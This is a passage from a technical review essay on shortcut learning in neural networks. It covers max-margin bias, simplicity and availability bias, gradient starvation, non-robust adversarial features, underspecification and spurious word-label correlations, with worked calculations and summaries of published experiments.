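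The guarantee covers only extreme cases because the constants in the proof make C₁ several million. For a single minority example among 1,000, the theorem applies only above 40 million dimensions, with B in the thousands. The corollary requires over 100 million training examples. But proofs of this kind often have loose constants, and the norm calculation suggests that the conclusion holds for much smaller problems.

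But the same calculation doesn't explain Puli and colleagues' run. With k = 100, d = 300 and B = 10, it gives s = 0.43, so the core feature should outweigh the shortcut. Allowing for overlaps doesn't remove the discrepancy, because they make memorising harder. More likely, gradient descent was still far from its limit after 50,000 passes, even though the loss was tiny. If so, the run is evidence against standard training, but not evidence that the max-margin separator is the cause.

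By Theorem 2, if d < n and a linear model instead gives every training example exactly the same positive margin, then with probability 1 it uses only the core feature. The shortcut raises margins on majority examples and lowers them on minority ones, and there are too few noise weights to cancel that difference on every example. Puli and colleagues therefore designed losses that penalise margins beyond a certain size, and these improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA.

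Penalising large weights, the usual remedy for memorisation, is less promising because the solution that combines the shortcut with noise is already the one with small weights. On artificial data with d = 800, the penalty raised test accuracy only to about 50%, and heavier penalties gave lower accuracy than no penalty.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* shows why controlling margins may not be enough. It proves that, for a linear network, a very strong penalty on the size of the output leads to the same decision boundary as squared error. Squared error has a finite target, so it gives no incentive to enlarge margins forever, but it can still favour the shortcut.

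In the simplest version, the examples form clusters whose centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin. A cluster holding a share π of the data gets a weight of π/(v + π), where v is the average variance within clusters. With v = 0.1, a majority cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.82 and a minority cluster with 5% gets 0.33. With v = 0.001, both get about 1.

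This is compatible with Theorem 2. In Puli and colleagues' data, the core feature doesn't vary within a class, so a model can give every example the same margin. When examples of a class differ from one another, as birds do, a linear model generally can't give them all the same margin, and controlling margins no longer guarantees that it will ignore the shortcut.

### Two skews

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, examined why standard training fails on tasks that should be easy. They considered only tasks in which the core feature always determines the label and has the same distribution in training and testing. The shortcut takes only two values in training, is independent of the core feature given the label, and occupies a separate part of the input. Each restriction rules out a familiar explanation for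 the failure.

The simplest such task has one core number, +1 or −1, and one shortcut number, +B or −B, which makes four possible points. As long as all four points occur, the max-margin separator ignores the shortcut, however strong the correlation. The task must therefore leave out something that leads networks to rely on grass when identifying cows.

One missing piece is variety within a class. Nagarajan and colleagues split handwritten digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and converted each image into a long list of numbers from which a linear model could separate the classes. The smallest weight norm needed to separate them grew as the training set grew. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more rare, hard cases.

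Fitting only the minority group through the core features therefore takes a much smaller norm than fitting the whole training set that way. The smallest-norm solution uses the shortcut for the majority and fits the core features mainly to the minority. They call this gap in norms a geometric skew. If r is the norm needed for the minority divided by the norm needed for the whole set, and B = 1, they prove that the shortcut's weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. With r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the shortcut lowers a margin by at least 1.2, which turns a margin of 1 into an error. With r = 0.95, the weight is at most about 0.05.

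Here the shortcut doesn't have to be large, because using the core feature requires a large weight norm. In Puli and colleagues' model, by contrast, using the core feature always requires a norm of 1, however many examples there are. Some weight on the shortcut isn't necessarily harmful, though, since Puli and colleagues trained a model that had it and still got every new minority example right.

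Nagarajan and colleagues call the other skew statistical. It appears even in the four-point task because training stops after a finite number of steps. At the start, all examples have about the same influence, so if the shortcut is right with probability p, the first steps move its weight in proportion to pB − (1 − p)B = (2p − 1)B. With p = 0.9 and B = 1, that is 0.8, compared with 1 for the core feature. Later steps could correct the shortcut's weight, but by then the gradients are very small.

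The four-point task shows how slow the correction is. With B = 1 and the loss e^(−margin), which behaves much like cross-entropy, the shortcut's weight settles where the influences of the two groups balance, at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 1.1 for p = 0.9. Training never removes this weight, but it matters less as the core feature's weight grows. Because that growth is logarithmic in time, going from a thousand steps to a million only roughly halves the shortcut's relative importance.

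To show the statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues had to remove the geometric skew. They made two copies of every picture, one with the shortcut matching the label and one with it reversed, then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new constraints, so they leave the smallest-norm separator unchanged. Even so, networks trained on the lopsided set made more errors when the researchers changed the shortcut's size and its correlation with the label at test time. This happened with both a fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on photographs of objects. For the same reason, as Puli and colleagues note, giving minority examples more weight in the loss doesn't change the max-margin solution, but deleting majority examples can.

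Within this class of easy tasks, linear models ignore the shortcut when neither skew is present. But both skews come from the correlation in the data and disappear when the shortcut predicts the label correctly only half the time. The results explain why a model can rely on a shortcut even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly, but they do not rule out the dataset as a cause.

### Beyond linear models and plain gradient descent

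Some nonlinear models also tend towards large margins. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) summarises earlier proofs for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Gradient descent takes these networks towards a solution that meets the first-order conditions for the largest margin, though another solution may have a larger one. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends such results to many commonly used architectures. Neither paper works out how relying on a shortcut affects the margin in a deep network, and the case that the training objective causes shortcut learning depends on that step.

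*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) gives evidence that a small portion of a deep network's neurons memorises examples from minority groups, leading to high training accuracy but poor test accuracy on those groups.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, showed that a network can come to rely on a shortcut without memorising its training data. They analysed a two-layer network trained on fresh examples at every step. The label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, and a third input is a shortcut. The network learns the shortcut first. Its margins on majority examples then become large, which shrinks the gradients and suppresses learning of the core feature. By the end of the training period they analysed, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority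 as the number of dimensions grows.

However, their proof requires the minority's share of the data to shrink towards zero as the number of dimensions increases. When the share stays constant, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature too, without forgetting the shortcut. The core feature in this task is also harder to compute than the shortcut, so the result doesn't isolate the loss as a cause.

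The choice of optimiser also matters. Most people train networks with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Puli and colleagues cite proofs that Adam also tends towards the ordinary max-margin separator. Zhang and colleagues object that those proofs depend on a tiny constant in Adam's formula, which takes over only after far more training than anyone does in practice. Ignoring that constant, they prove that Adam minimises the largest single weight instead of the sum of squares. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that Adam can still return to the ordinary separator on some datasets if it processes one example at a time. Puli and colleagues used Adam for their experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA, so their theorem doesn't directly cover those results. Adam may make memorising even easier, because if only the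 largest weight counts, thousands of small noise weights count no more than one.

The conditions of Theorem 1 also limit how far the objective can be blamed. The theorem requires a strong shortcut and few minority examples, which are facts about the dataset, and a large B, which is a property of the input. In the example with 30 minority examples and 3,000 dimensions, changing B from 10 to 1 lowers s from 0.95 to 0.49. The two features then nearly cancel on a new minority example, and the model does little better than chance. With B = 0.5, s is 0.20 and the model gets almost all new minority examples right. The loss and the optimiser are the same in all three cases, and only the size of the shortcut relative to the core feature changes. A photograph has no given value of B, and the size of the background feature relative to the bird feature may depend on the network as well as on the picture.

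## The case that networks prefer simple and easily extracted features

A network that extracts backgrounds more easily than birds would behave like Puli and colleagues' linear model with a large shortcut, and could rely on the background even when the bird predicts the label better. Researchers test this idea by building datasets in which they know exactly how well each feature predicts the label, then checking which features the trained networks use.

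### When the worse cue wins

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* measures how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. The simplest features need one piece, because their positive values belong to one class and their negative values to the other. The complex features, called "slabs", divide the number line into intervals that alternate between the two classes. A 5-slab feature has five intervals, so a classifier needs four thresholds to use it.

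In the first dataset, each example has one simple feature and 49 five-slab features, and any one of the 50 is enough to determine the label. After training networks on it, the researchers shuffled features among the test examples, so that the shuffled features no longer carried information about the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all 49 slab features didn't change their predictions. The networks were able to learn the slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy once the researchers removed the simple feature.

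The same happened with pictures that had a handwritten digit in the top half and a vehicle in the bottom half. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them scored 95.4% when the vehicles were the only cue available.

A network loses nothing by using only one of several perfect features, but networks also relied on a simple feature when it was less accurate than the others. In another experiment, the simple feature was right 95% of the time, while each 7-slab feature was always right. Networks trained on this data scored about 95% on new examples, and shuffling the simple feature again reduced them to guessing. When the simple feature was left out of the training data, the same networks scored 100%. Adding the less accurate feature therefore lowered accuracy even on data drawn like the training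 data, and an extensive search over training settings did not fix this.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that a network is only exploiting its data correctly. The Bayes-optimal predictor relies on grass when grass predicts "cow" better than a blurred outline does, but here it would have used the slabs. Slabs are artificial, and gradient descent is known to struggle with such features when they have many intervals, but networks can quickly learn those with only five or seven.

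The results also complicate the explanation based on margins. Combining all the features would put each example much further from the decision boundary than using one. Yet the paper proves that when a network with one hidden layer is trained on data with one simple feature and one 3-slab feature, its weights on the simple feature become far larger than those on the slab. The proof uses hinge loss, which penalises only margins below a fixed target, so the bias can arise without the constant pressure for larger margins that cross-entropy creates. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, point out that "margin" is ambiguous here, because a network can have the largest possible margin in its hidden layer while its boundary lies very close to the examples in the input space.

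In such experiments, researchers decide what counts as a feature when they build the data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, object that earlier work had no general definition of a feature. They propose a definition for networks with one hidden layer and show that these networks have a simplicity bias under that definition.

### Colour before shape

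In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on data in which several cues each predicted the class perfectly. Their first dataset contains pictures of simple objects that vary in colour, shape, size and orientation. In training, the four cues always varied together, so one class might consist only of small red squares at a particular angle. The test pictures contained every combination. A network that had learned only colour would get 100% if the researchers scored its answers by colour, and a third, which is chance with three classes, if they scored them by any other cue.

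A fully connected network and a vision transformer (which processes a picture as a sequence of patches) came close to this extreme. A convolutional network also relied mostly on colour, but made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out, size took its place.

Their second dataset consists of photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. All three kinds of network favoured ethnicity, followed by gender and then age. No cue dominated as colour had, and the three together did not fully account for the networks' answers, so the networks probably also used unlabelled features. Scimeca and colleagues infer that networks favour skin colour. That is plausible, given the result with coloured objects, but they did not test skin colour separately from other facial features.

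To explain the order, they estimated how complex each cue is by finding the smallest convolutional network that could learn it with less than 1% error on the training pictures. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The convolutional network had used the cues in the same order.

They connect this to an argument about random networks. If K(f) is the length of the shortest description of a function f, then the probability that randomly chosen weights produce f is at most about 2^(−aK(f)+b), where a and b don't depend on f. Complex functions are therefore rare among all possible settings of the weights, and a search is more likely to end at a simple one. The argument is suggestive, but the formula gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular simple function is common. It also concerns weights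 drawn at random, whereas gradient descent follows a path. As a partial check, the researchers started training near a solution that used a particular cue and measured how far they could move the starting point before the network switched to another cue. They could move it farthest when the solution used colour.

### How one feature starves another

Studies of networks with random weights don't show what happens during training. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for one training process that could produce the same preference. They considered data in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another appears in only some. Learning the frequent feature greatly slowed the learning of the rarer one.

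Quickly learned features hinder the learning of slower ones because an example influences training less as its margin grows. For cross-entropy, that influence is 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin, so it falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.0067 once a quickly learned feature has raised the margin to 5. If the example also contains a feature that is slower to learn, the example then provides hardly any signal for learning it.

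Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated this preference with points in a plane that formed two interlocking crescents, one for each class. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network learned an almost straight boundary that used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, other optimisers and the usual ways of preventing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

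"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" formally defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the network's final response to the second. It proves that starvation occurs when a very wide network is trained using cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights, and two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" in this theory mixes up predictivity and availability.

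Starvation is complete only if the shortcut never fails. A shortcut that contributes 5 to the margins of majority examples contributes −5 to the margin of a minority example, and that example's influence is 0.993. The remaining signal therefore depends on the number of minority examples.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) calculated the effect. If the shortcut is right with probability p and part of the network has already learned to use it as well as possible, that part outputs ln(p/(1 − p)) in the direction the shortcut indicates. Majority examples then have an influence of 1 − p and minority examples p, so the average is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p), compared with 0.5 without the shortcut. The gradient for the core feature is therefore multiplied by 4p(1 − p), which is 0.36 when the shortcut is right 90% of the time and 0.04 when it is right 99% of the time.

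In their experiments, both features were usually parities. A parity of degree k is the product of k inputs, each +1 or −1, and it gets much harder to learn as k grows. They measured how long a two-layer network took to learn the core feature from unlimited new examples. Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, but even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature slowed learning. Raising the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, after which the delay grew sharply.

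Yet the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. Such a delay does lasting harm only if training ends or the data run out first. Qiu and colleagues found that slower learning was associated with worse results on datasets of limited size.

The shortcut also stayed in the network. Separate groups of hidden units had learned the two features, and the group that computed the shortcut kept its weights after the other group had caught up. It kept them because using the shortcut still lowers the loss. For p = 0.9, the shortcut contribution that minimizes the loss is 2.2 before the network has learned the core feature. As the core feature's contribution grows, that value falls only to 1.1, the same figure as in Nagarajan and colleagues' four-point task. But once the core feature contributes more than the shortcut, the network classifies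 minority examples correctly.

Networks do not always learn the shortcut first. Qiu and colleagues also used "staircase" features, in which learning one part makes the next easier to learn, and found that networks learned the core feature and the shortcut at the same time. They consider staircase features closer to real data than parities.

### A shortcut that hides XOR

LaBonte and Muthukumar analyzed the competition mathematically from the first training step to the last, without assuming that the network had already learned the shortcut. In their task, known as XOR, the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign. Each example has d inputs, all +1 or −1 and mostly noise, and the shortcut disagrees with the label in a fraction λ of the examples. The hidden units are ReLUs, which output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise output it unchanged.

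The shortcut has an early advantage because it correlates with the label on its own, so the first step of training already changes its weights. Neither of the two XOR inputs does. A unit gets a useful signal about one of them only if it happens to have some weight on the other. Training then goes through these phases:

1. **Phase Ia** is very short. In some units, the weight on the shortcut starts with a sign that makes the unit vote against it, and training corrects the sign.
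2. **Phase Ib** is also short. The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar percentage rate, but the extra push they get at each step is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end, the network's answer nearly always matches the shortcut.
3. **Phase II** takes up most of the training. Majority and minority examples have margins of about the same size but opposite sign. The large majority margins shrink the gradients, which slows the growth of the shortcut and almost stops that of XOR.

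The main theorem also bounds how quickly accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group as d grows. With high probability, the remaining gap is at most d^(−C) for some constant C. Training lasts about as long as the same kind of network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, so the difficulty of XOR alone can't explain the failure on the minority group.

The minority share λ must shrink faster than 1/log d because of Phase II, where the shortcut's growth is proportional to 1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^(−m)), with m the typical size of a margin. Growth stops when e^(−m) is about equal to λ. The proof follows m until it reaches roughly log log d. At that point e^(−m) is about 1/log d, so λ must be smaller than that for the shortcut to still be growing.

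With a fixed minority share, the shortcut's weight overshoots this point and then falls, so the network may learn XOR. In simulations with d = 100, the shortcut dominated when λ was 0.1. With large enough minority shares, several units began to learn XOR after around 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed an idealised version with a single unit, in which the XOR weight grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the minority share. The rate is 0.40 for a minority share of 10%, 0.09 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%. The formula contains the same factor, 2λ(1 − λ), as Qiu and colleagues' calculation. So the two papers' results, which seem to conflict over whether the network ever learns the core feature, probably describe the same delay. The delay is finite for any fixed minority share but grows without limit as the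 share shrinks, and in the theorem it is longer than the training period.

### Predictivity against availability

All these experiments use features that differ in kind, such as a digit and a vehicle, or a single input and a product of two, so it is hard to say how much easier one is than the other. Hermann and colleagues built a generator that sets predictivity and availability separately.

Each example starts as two hidden numbers, a shortcut z_s and a core feature z_c. Given the label y, they are drawn from normal distributions with variance 1 and means yμ_s and yμ_c, respectively. The further a feature's mean is from zero, the more often its sign matches the label. A mean at distance 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.90, and one at 1.04 gives 0.85. Within each class, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6.

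The generator then turns the two numbers into an input of 100 numbers. It multiplies each feature by its own random direction and by an amplification α, and adds the results:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Amplifying a feature is like making an object in a picture larger or repeating it. The generator can also change a feature's availability by nesting it, which means passing it through several layers of a random network that a learner has to undo to recover the feature. Neither amplification nor nesting changes how well the feature predicts the label.

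The researchers score a trained network by presenting it with 900 evenly spaced combinations of z_s and z_c. Reliance is how closely the network's answers follow the sign of the shortcut minus how closely they follow the sign of the core feature. It is +1 for a network that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier, which also uses the shortcut to some extent.

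When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. They also showed a bias toward the shortcut when it was less predictive than the core feature (0.85 against 0.90) but amplified 64-fold. Hermann and colleagues conclude that availability can override predictivity.

A positive bias shows that amplification has pulled a network away from the optimal rule and towards the shortcut, but the network may still rely more on the core feature. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut, and its reliance is about −0.67. A network therefore needs a bias above 0.67 before it relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature. The one network whose boundary they plot scored 0.53, which would be too low.

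On this dataset, deeper networks were more biased. In another comparison, with equally predictive features and 32-fold amplification, networks with nonlinear units were more biased than networks with linear ones. Nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut also increased the bias.

The effect also appeared with pictures. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, learned to label images containing a circle and a square, whose colours represented the two features. It became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if its colour was less predictive than the square's.

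Hermann and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds in which they varied how often the background matched the bird. The background affected the network's answers much more than its predictivity would justify, and they conclude that the background must be more available than the bird. Alone, this result supports their conclusion only by elimination, because "availability" is just a name for whatever predictivity leaves unexplained. Their next experiment is better evidence. The network classified more birds correctly on mismatched backgrounds when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or removed the background's colour.

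### Why linear models give different answers

The theory behind these results uses the neural tangent kernel. When a network is very wide, training changes each weight so little that the network behaves like a simpler method, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The kernel is the formula for that similarity. It can be broken down into eigenfunctions, basic patterns that the network combines to form its output. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, and the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

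Hermann and colleagues assume that the examples of each class lie very close together. They then stretch one feature slightly and calculate how much the shape of the prediction changes. In a linear network, it is equally sensitive to both features. In a two-layer ReLU network, using an approximate kernel, the sensitivities first differ at the ninth derivative, and the difference has the same sign as

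a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²,

where a is a feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its class centres from zero. The network is therefore more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of the two. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, the shortcut has the larger product once its amplification is more than 1.24 times that of the core feature.

This gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and a difference that appears only at the ninth derivative could be very small. The result for linear networks is also weaker than it sounds, because the measure would be zero however heavily the network relied on the amplified feature. Under the paper's assumptions, a linear kernel has only one pattern, so amplifying a feature multiplies the whole prediction by a constant, which the measure ignores.

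The experiments with linear networks do show little bias, though, while the linear model of Puli and colleagues relied heavily on its shortcut. The two setups differ in several ways:

| | Hermann and colleagues | Puli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Training examples | 3,200 | 1,000 |
| Directions in which inputs vary | 2 | 300 |
| Accuracy of the core feature alone | 90% | 100% |
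| Can a linear model fit every training example? | No | Yes |

Hermann and colleagues' inputs have 100 numbers but contain no noise, so they vary in only two directions. Nothing in an input is specific to one example, so a linear model can't memorise the minority examples. Squared error then has a single best solution, which for data of this kind is also the optimal classifier. Making a feature 64 times larger makes its weight 64 times smaller and leaves the predictions unchanged. In Puli and colleagues' model, noise makes memorising possible and training tends towards small weights, which favours large features. Linear models are therefore free of shortcut bias when the best fit is unique and matches the optimal classifier, but not in general.

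*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* supports this reading. Its linear networks favour the shortcut under squared error only because the clusters have some spread. The paper also questions the assumption that examples of a class lie close together, since in real datasets they do not. The kernel can also be used to calculate how much faster these networks learn the shortcut. In the example with majority and minority clusters, a cluster's eigenvalue is its share of the data plus the average variance. With a variance of 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.55 for the majority cluster and 0.15 for the minority cluster, so the network learns the majority's pattern nearly four times as fast.

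The paper then measures availability in real networks by how closely a set of labels lines up with the patterns that have the largest eigenvalues in the network's kernel. On Waterbirds and CelebA, labels based on the shortcut scored higher than the true labels. But the researchers had chosen those shortcut labels by looking at a trained network's mistakes, so their higher scores are not very surprising. In another experiment that avoids this problem, they put a small patch in the corner of handwritten digits as a shortcut, and its availability rose as they enlarged it from one pixel to 49.

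### Does availability belong to the network or the picture?

Amplifying a feature, enlarging a circle and removing background all change the input but not the network, so someone who blames datasets could count these experiments as evidence for their own view. If birds filled more of the frame, networks would rely on them more, and whoever took or chose the photographs could have arranged that. Even Pezeshki and colleagues' crescent experiment fits this reading, because a slight change in the data determined whether the network used one coordinate or both.

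Scimeca and colleagues' results also seem to support this view. They found that three very different architectures favoured the same cues, and they take this as a sign that the order of preference depends on the cues alone. That goes too far, because all three networks received the same pixels and learned by gradient descent, and either may have given them a shared bias. Architecture also matters sometimes, as the star-and-moon pictures showed.

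Availability does depend on both the input and the network, but this objection doesn't establish the dataset view, which is that a network follows a shortcut because the shortcut predicts the label. Multiplying a feature by 64 adds no information about the label and leaves the optimal classifier's predictions unchanged, so if a network's predictions change, something other than the correlation must be responsible. The experiments that varied depth and the type of unit are more direct evidence of this, because the bias changed while the data stayed fixed.

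Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks given two equally predictive features typically favoured the one that a linear model could read more accurately from their hidden units before training. This gives researchers a way to identify the more available feature in advance. If they could identify it only by seeing which one a network ended up using, availability would explain little about the network's preference.

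Hermann and colleagues go further and call the tendency to learn shortcuts a fundamental characteristic of deep nonlinear architectures. Their experiments support the narrower claim that networks prefer available features (people, too, tend to prefer simple rules). Whether this preference does harm still depends on the data. If the shortcut is right only half the time, 4p(1 − p) equals 1 and the core feature keeps its full gradient. At the other extreme, colour never gives the wrong answer in Scimeca and colleagues' training pictures, so a network that sorts them by colour makes no training errors.

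## The case that the intended task was never specified

A network that sorts Scimeca and colleagues' training pictures by colour fits the labels and achieves a low loss. Calling its rule a shortcut means comparing it with what the designers wanted. On the third view, shortcut learning is a mismatch between the learned rule and that intention, which neither the dataset nor the optimiser contains.

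Researchers do not agree on what they intend models to learn. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and recorded the objections to spurious correlations in each. Some papers gave several reasons. In 44%, the objection was that the correlations fail on new data, in 36% that they are irrelevant to the task, in 28% that they do harm, and in 18% that a person would not use them. Only 4% relied on the usual statistical definition of a spurious correlation as one without a causal link.

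The most common complaint about shortcuts, that they fail on other distributions, is incomplete unless someone specifies which distributions matter, because no rule works on all of them. Whether a cue is relevant also depends on how the task is specified. Bell and Wang describe a photograph of an angler holding up a tench, a freshwater fish, from the image collection ImageNet. The angler counts as background only because ImageNet has a label for "tench" but none for "angler".

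### Patterns that people do not use

An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a network now gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that these errors can come from real regularities in the data, whereas many researchers had treated them as malfunctions.

They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to every picture:

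average of [min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. Standard training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because any useful feature lowers the loss.

To show that non-robust features exist, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They took a picture of a dog, for example, altered it imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and relabelled it "cat". After they had done this to the whole training set, it looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

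With randomly chosen new labels, the network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every image in a class got the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled "cats". The visible features pointed to the wrong answer throughout training, yet the network scored 43.7%. It must have learned from the invisible alterations, which therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

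The patterns that adversarial examples exploit predict the label both in training and on new photographs. They fail only when somebody tampers with the picture, so whether they are shortcuts depends on whether the designer cares about tampering. This is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a human-centric phenomenon.

Another of their experiments seems to favour the dataset view. They built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a robust network. Standard training on this set produced a network with considerable robustness, even though only the data had changed. But to train the original robust network, somebody had to decide which alterations to the input should not matter. The new training set therefore reflected the designers' intention, because it was built using that network.

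Later work questions how widely the argument applies. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of weights, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as they seem, since a network should be able to learn good general representations from truly useful features alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, networks and people differ less in what they use than the mislabelled training set suggests.

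### Equal scores and different rules

If the data and the training procedure don't determine which rule a network learns, repeating the same training could produce different rules. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that perform equally well on new data from the same distribution as the training data.

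One of their examples is a standard epidemic model, in which early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days people stay infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.1 a day both with β = 0.2 and D = 10 and with β = 0.6 and D = 2. But the first epidemic peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 1.5%.

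To look for the same problem in image classifiers, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of them, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

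They also trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then measured how much more readily each copy matched "she" than "he" to an occupation, and compared this with the real share of women in that occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the copies, a slightly wider range than earlier work had found between different types of model. On MultiNLI, a test of natural language inference, the copies' accuracies were within about a point of each other. These scores barely predicted how the copies ranked on HANS, a test in which two sentences can share most of their words without one entailing the other.

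D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, where the most accurate rule on the training distribution has to use the shortcut, as in the earlier example with grass and a blurred outline. A structural failure should show up in every copy, and removing the shortcut should lower accuracy on ordinary tests. With underspecification, removing it can leave that accuracy unchanged. They found a likely case of underspecification in a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. The model relied partly on the time of day, but a version trained without timestamps did equally well on ordinary test data.

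The random seed accounts for little of the failure on pixelated pictures, though. The copies lost 56 points on average, and the seed typically changed the result by only two or three. Likewise, no copy of BERT had a gender correlation near zero. In each case, the copies shared their data and training procedure, and something in these pushed them in the same direction. Changing only the seed explores a small part of the possible rules, as D'Amour and colleagues point out, but a wider range of possible rules would not explain why training kept producing similar ones.

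### When any telltale word is spurious

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) state what the intended task is before they look at any model. They define a competency problem as one in which no single simple feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. With two labels, each should have a 50% probability given any one word. They argue that language understanding is a problem of this kind, so every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

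Gardner and colleagues give the example of the word "amazing" in a film review. It usually signals approval, and they accept that a program meant only to sort reviews should use it. But "amazing" can also follow "not" or be sarcastic, so a program meant to show that it understands language should not answer from that word alone. Whether the correlation is spurious therefore depends on the program's purpose, even when the dataset is the same.

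To find such words, they compare p, the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label, with p₀, the share expected if the word gave no information. For n occurrences,

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is 1/3. Suppose a word occurs with "neutral" 37% of the time:

| Occurrences | z |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 7.8 |

A z of 2.5 would be good evidence of bias only for a word chosen in advance, because some of SNLI's roughly 28,000 different words would reach it by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore correct for the number of words, which raises the threshold to about 5. The word in the example would cross that threshold after roughly 4,100 occurrences.

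Larger datasets thus expose smaller human biases without diluting them. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer in a two-label task. The writer thinks of balanced examples but rejects an example with probability r if it pairs a given word with the "wrong" label. The word then has the favoured label with probability 1/(2 − r), which is 52.6% when r is 0.1, however many examples the writer produces. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for "neutral" were "for" and "to", which fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose to neutral sentences.

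A high z shows that a bias exists, but the bias can still be small. A word that appears with a label 37% of the time is a weak cue at any sample size. To see whether models pick up such cues, Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model single words with no other text. On SNLI, the model's probability for a label was 7.9 to 14.7 points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. On a much smaller dataset, the difference was 2.2 points for the one label they tested. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

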